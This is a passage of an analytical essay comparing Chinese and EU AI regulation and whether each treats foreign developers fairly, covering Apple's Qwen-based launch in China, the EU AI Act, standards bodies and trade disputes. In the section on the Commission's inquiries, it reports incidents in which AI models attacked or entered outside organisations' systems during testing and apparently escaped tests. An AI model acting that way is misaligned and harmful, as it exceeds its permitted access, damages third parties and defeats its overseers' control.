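Some of that delay had little to do with safety. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that the CAC was holding up Apple and Alibaba's application amid the trade war with the United States. The filing number in China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) appears to contain a June 2025 date, so the process probably took at least a year. Meanwhile, Apple's Chinese competitors were already selling phones with AI assistants.

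Apple filed through a Shanghai subsidiary, according to 李's *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列* (2026). Applicants go through the cyberspace office where they are based, so a developer with no Chinese office would first have to set one up or find a partner. Apple also had to deal with the industry ministry, whose licence record for one iPhone had to list the filing numbers of Apple's model and two Alibaba models, according to China Daily. The July acceptance covered only phones. Apple needed a further filing for tablets and laptops, which a headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) dates to November.

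Alibaba gained a lot from this arrangement. China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reports that users will be able to sign in with a Qwen account and, if they give permission, send questions, photos and documents to Qwen through Siri. Hüber, in *Qwen-Chatbot*, compares this to the ChatGPT feature that Apple introduced elsewhere in 2024. A Chinese chatbot therefore has the place on iPhones in China that an American one has in the United States.

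Apple could choose among Chinese suppliers, and Alibaba's chairman said Apple had talked to several. It could not realistically choose OpenAI, because OpenAI doesn't serve China and none of its models had been filed there. The barrier kept out OpenAI but not Apple, which gets access in exchange for giving a local company a valuable connection to its customers.

The Chinese release is also incomplete. TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) reports that the November test version had translation, writing tools and photo editing, but not the next generation of Siri. The missing Siri alone is poor evidence of Chinese discrimination because, as Hüber notes, the EU doesn't have it either. When Apple held back AI features in Europe in 2024, it blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms.

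### A neutral law with mostly foreign targets

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and it sets the same safety duties for all. A developer based outside the EU usually also has to appoint a representative inside it. The representative costs some money but gives regulators someone to contact, and the developer doesn't need a joint venture or a local model.

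Most of the burden still falls on foreigners, because few European companies make models this large. Suppose the law covers 16 American developers, 2 Chinese and 2 European, and the Commission investigates 8 of the Americans, 1 of the Chinese and 1 of the Europeans. Americans would account for 80 percent of the investigations, but the Commission would have treated the three groups equally, because it investigated half of each. The treatment would be unequal if the groups had equally bad safety records and the Commission never investigated a European company.

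Disclosure duties may also burden Chinese developers more than others. Mills cites a Concordia AI report that found only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release in the year to June 2026. This burden would also be an unequal impact, because any developer can run the tests.

### The Commission's first inquiries

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Mills reports that by 1 September it had sent requests for information about safety, security, copyright and transparency to more than 30 AI companies. The requests probably reached smaller developers, perhaps including European ones, because there are fewer than 30 companies at the frontier. Mills doesn't name the recipients. A list of them by nationality would be some of the best available evidence on whether the Commission treats foreign and European developers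 equally.

In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission wanted to know whether the attacks had affected EU-based organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was "currently assessing the replies".

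The legal basis is uncertain because the Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers dispute this, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). If the Commission reads the Act broadly enough to cover such incidents, it will have to apply the same reading to a laboratory in Paris.

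The choice of targets doesn't look like an attempt to protect a European company from American ones. Both companies admitted to serious breaches, and nobody appears to have reported a similar attack by a European model. The choice is harder to explain given what other American companies' models have done. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had entered three real companies' systems during a security test, according to Mills, and Meta's Muse Spark had altered an outside company's systems. Bloomberg named neither as a target. There may be good reasons, such as the location of the victims, but the Commission should be able to give them.

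### Is Mistral a protected champion?

The French developer Mistral signed the same Code of Practice as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the EU's AI Act has no exemption for it. When negotiators chose the Act's compute threshold in December 2023, very few models were above it and all of Mistral's were below, so critics could reasonably suspect that it was chosen to target American companies. But a fixed threshold doesn't protect a company once it trains models with more compute, and Mistral has probably crossed it since.

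European opposition to the AI Act is also evidence against the protectionist theory. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, and the French developer Mistral lobbied against strict rules. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive joined dozens of European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act by two years, which companies rarely do when a law shields them from competition.

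European governments favour Mistral when they buy AI. In November 2025 France and Germany announced plans to work with Mistral and the German software company SAP on AI for public administration, partly to depend less on American suppliers. This preference is based on origin rather than a safety test, so it is industrial policy and not evidence about the AI Act.

### Who writes the technical standards

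A law can be neutral while the technical standards under it favour local companies. The EU asks its standards bodies to turn general legal duties into detailed specifications, called harmonised standards. If a company follows one of these standards, regulators presume that it complies with the law. A company may use another method, but it must then prove that the method works.

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two bodies whose members are national standards institutes, to write the standards for AI. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. If they don't produce the standards, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself.

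The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington institute whose Center for Data Innovation published the high estimates of the Act's costs, attacked this power while the Act was still a draft. *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards*, an ITIF paper, argues that the EU wants to give its companies an advantage by ignoring international standards. It says the Commission could set an impossible deadline, declare the standards bodies late, and then let officials draft the specifications in private with no right of appeal. ITIF also objects that a joint committee of two international standards organisations had already been working on AI for years.

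ITIF rejects the European argument that local standards protect European values, because the EU can put those values in its laws. It adds that China and Japan both tried local technical standards and found that their own companies struggled to sell abroad.

The EU has two replies. First, common specifications are an exceptional fallback under the final Act. The Commission may use them only if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, and no suitable harmonised standard is expected soon. It must withdraw them once such a standard exists. Second, European officials say that many international AI standards help organisations manage risks to themselves, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A standard designed to protect an organisation may not serve the Act's purpose, in which case Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement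 would let the EU depart from it.

The final text also weakens ITIF's claim that companies would have to follow common specifications to sell in Europe, because a developer can use a different method if it shows that the result is at least as good. This option protects developers, but it is expensive for a small foreign company, which would have to prove equivalence to the same officials who wrote the specification.

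ITIF's claim about who gets to vote is better supported. In 2022 the EU changed its rules so that only national standards institutes from the EU and its close partners can take the main decisions on standards the Commission requests. One aim was to reduce the influence of foreign companies at ETSI, a third standards body, where companies vote directly. American companies can still join through their European subsidiaries, but they have less power than before.

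A rule that defers to international standards bodies would not necessarily be neutral, although every country at least has a chance to object. SESEC counts ten AI standards led by China at the international committee, about 13 percent of the total.

### American pressure on European rules

In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. That August, the United States and the EU promised in a joint statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU said this did not cover its main digital laws. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named Mistral among those that had benefited from open access to the American market.

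Most of these complaints concerned laws on social media and large platforms, not frontier AI. By May 2024 the Commission had designated seven companies as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. Five were American, one (ByteDance) was Chinese, and one (Booking) was a Dutch business with an American parent. American officials believe the law is aimed at their companies. The Commission answers that the criteria are based on size and market position, and that American companies happen to meet them most often.

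The numbers alone can't settle that dispute. It would help to find a European company that meets the criteria but escapes the rules, or an American one that the Commission treats more harshly than a European one for the same conduct. The threat against Mistral is easier to classify because it didn't depend on anything Mistral had done, so a restriction on that basis would be unequal treatment by origin.

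Trade pressure could also bias safety enforcement in favour of foreign companies. If the Commission dropped a justified case against OpenAI to avoid a tariff and then fined Mistral for a similar failure, it would be discriminating against the European company.

### Naming countries as risks

China criticised the EU's draft revision of its Cybersecurity Act, which covers "high-risk suppliers", in the WTO's services council. *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* (Feng, 2026) reports that the EU could designate a country as a cybersecurity risk and exclude such suppliers from 18 sectors. At an earlier WTO meeting, in May 2026, China called the criteria "arbitrary" and non-technical. It said the draft broke the rules on equal treatment and that the EU had not justified using the national security exception.

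China's commerce ministry had already asked the Commission to delete the provisions on risky countries and non-technical risks, and threatened countermeasures if the EU went ahead. The accounting firm KPMG and the Chinese chamber of commerce in the EU estimated that replacing Chinese suppliers would cost €367.8 billion over five years. The chamber represents the companies that would lose the business, and the estimate doesn't account for any attacks the law might prevent.

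A non-technical criterion can have a sound basis. Since 2021, Chinese law has required makers of network products to report security flaws to the government within 48 hours of finding them. A European hospital might worry about that even if its supplier's code were excellent, because the danger comes from the supplier's legal obligations and no test of the product would reveal it.

The draft would be easier to defend if suppliers could answer the concern, for example by showing that such laws don't apply to their European business. A list of countries that gave suppliers no way to seek an exemption would penalize even careful companies. The draft could apply to AI models if regulators treat a model as part of the equipment in a sensitive sector.

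### The two systems side by side

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Main rules and risk categories are public, the regulator's own test questions are not | The Act and Code are public, some technical standards are unfinished |
| Permission before launch | Required for most public chatbots | Not required for general-purpose models |
| Access to testing | Through the cyberspace office where the company is based | The developer tests, with outside evaluators under the Code |
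| Reasons for refusal | The CAC publishes acceptances, but not refusals or the reasons for them | The Commission must give reasons for its decisions |
| Appeal | Possible in law, but no developer is known to have overturned a refusal | EU courts |
| Foreign companies | Apple's and Samsung's phone services accepted, leading American chatbots absent | Leading American chatbots and many Chinese models available |

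Foreign companies can benefit from the right to appeal in Europe. EU courts overturned a €1.06 billion fine on the American chipmaker Intel, although the Commission imposed a smaller fine during the case, which ran from 2009 to 2024, longer than a start-up could wait. In China, a developer that doesn't know why the CAC refused its model can't easily fix the problem, let alone argue that a Chinese competitor's model passed with the same problem.

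Italy's privacy regulator has blocked both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but the two companies responded differently and got different results. The regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and published its objections, which included the lack of age checks. OpenAI made changes to address them, and ChatGPT returned within a month. The regulator blocked DeepSeek in January 2025, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.
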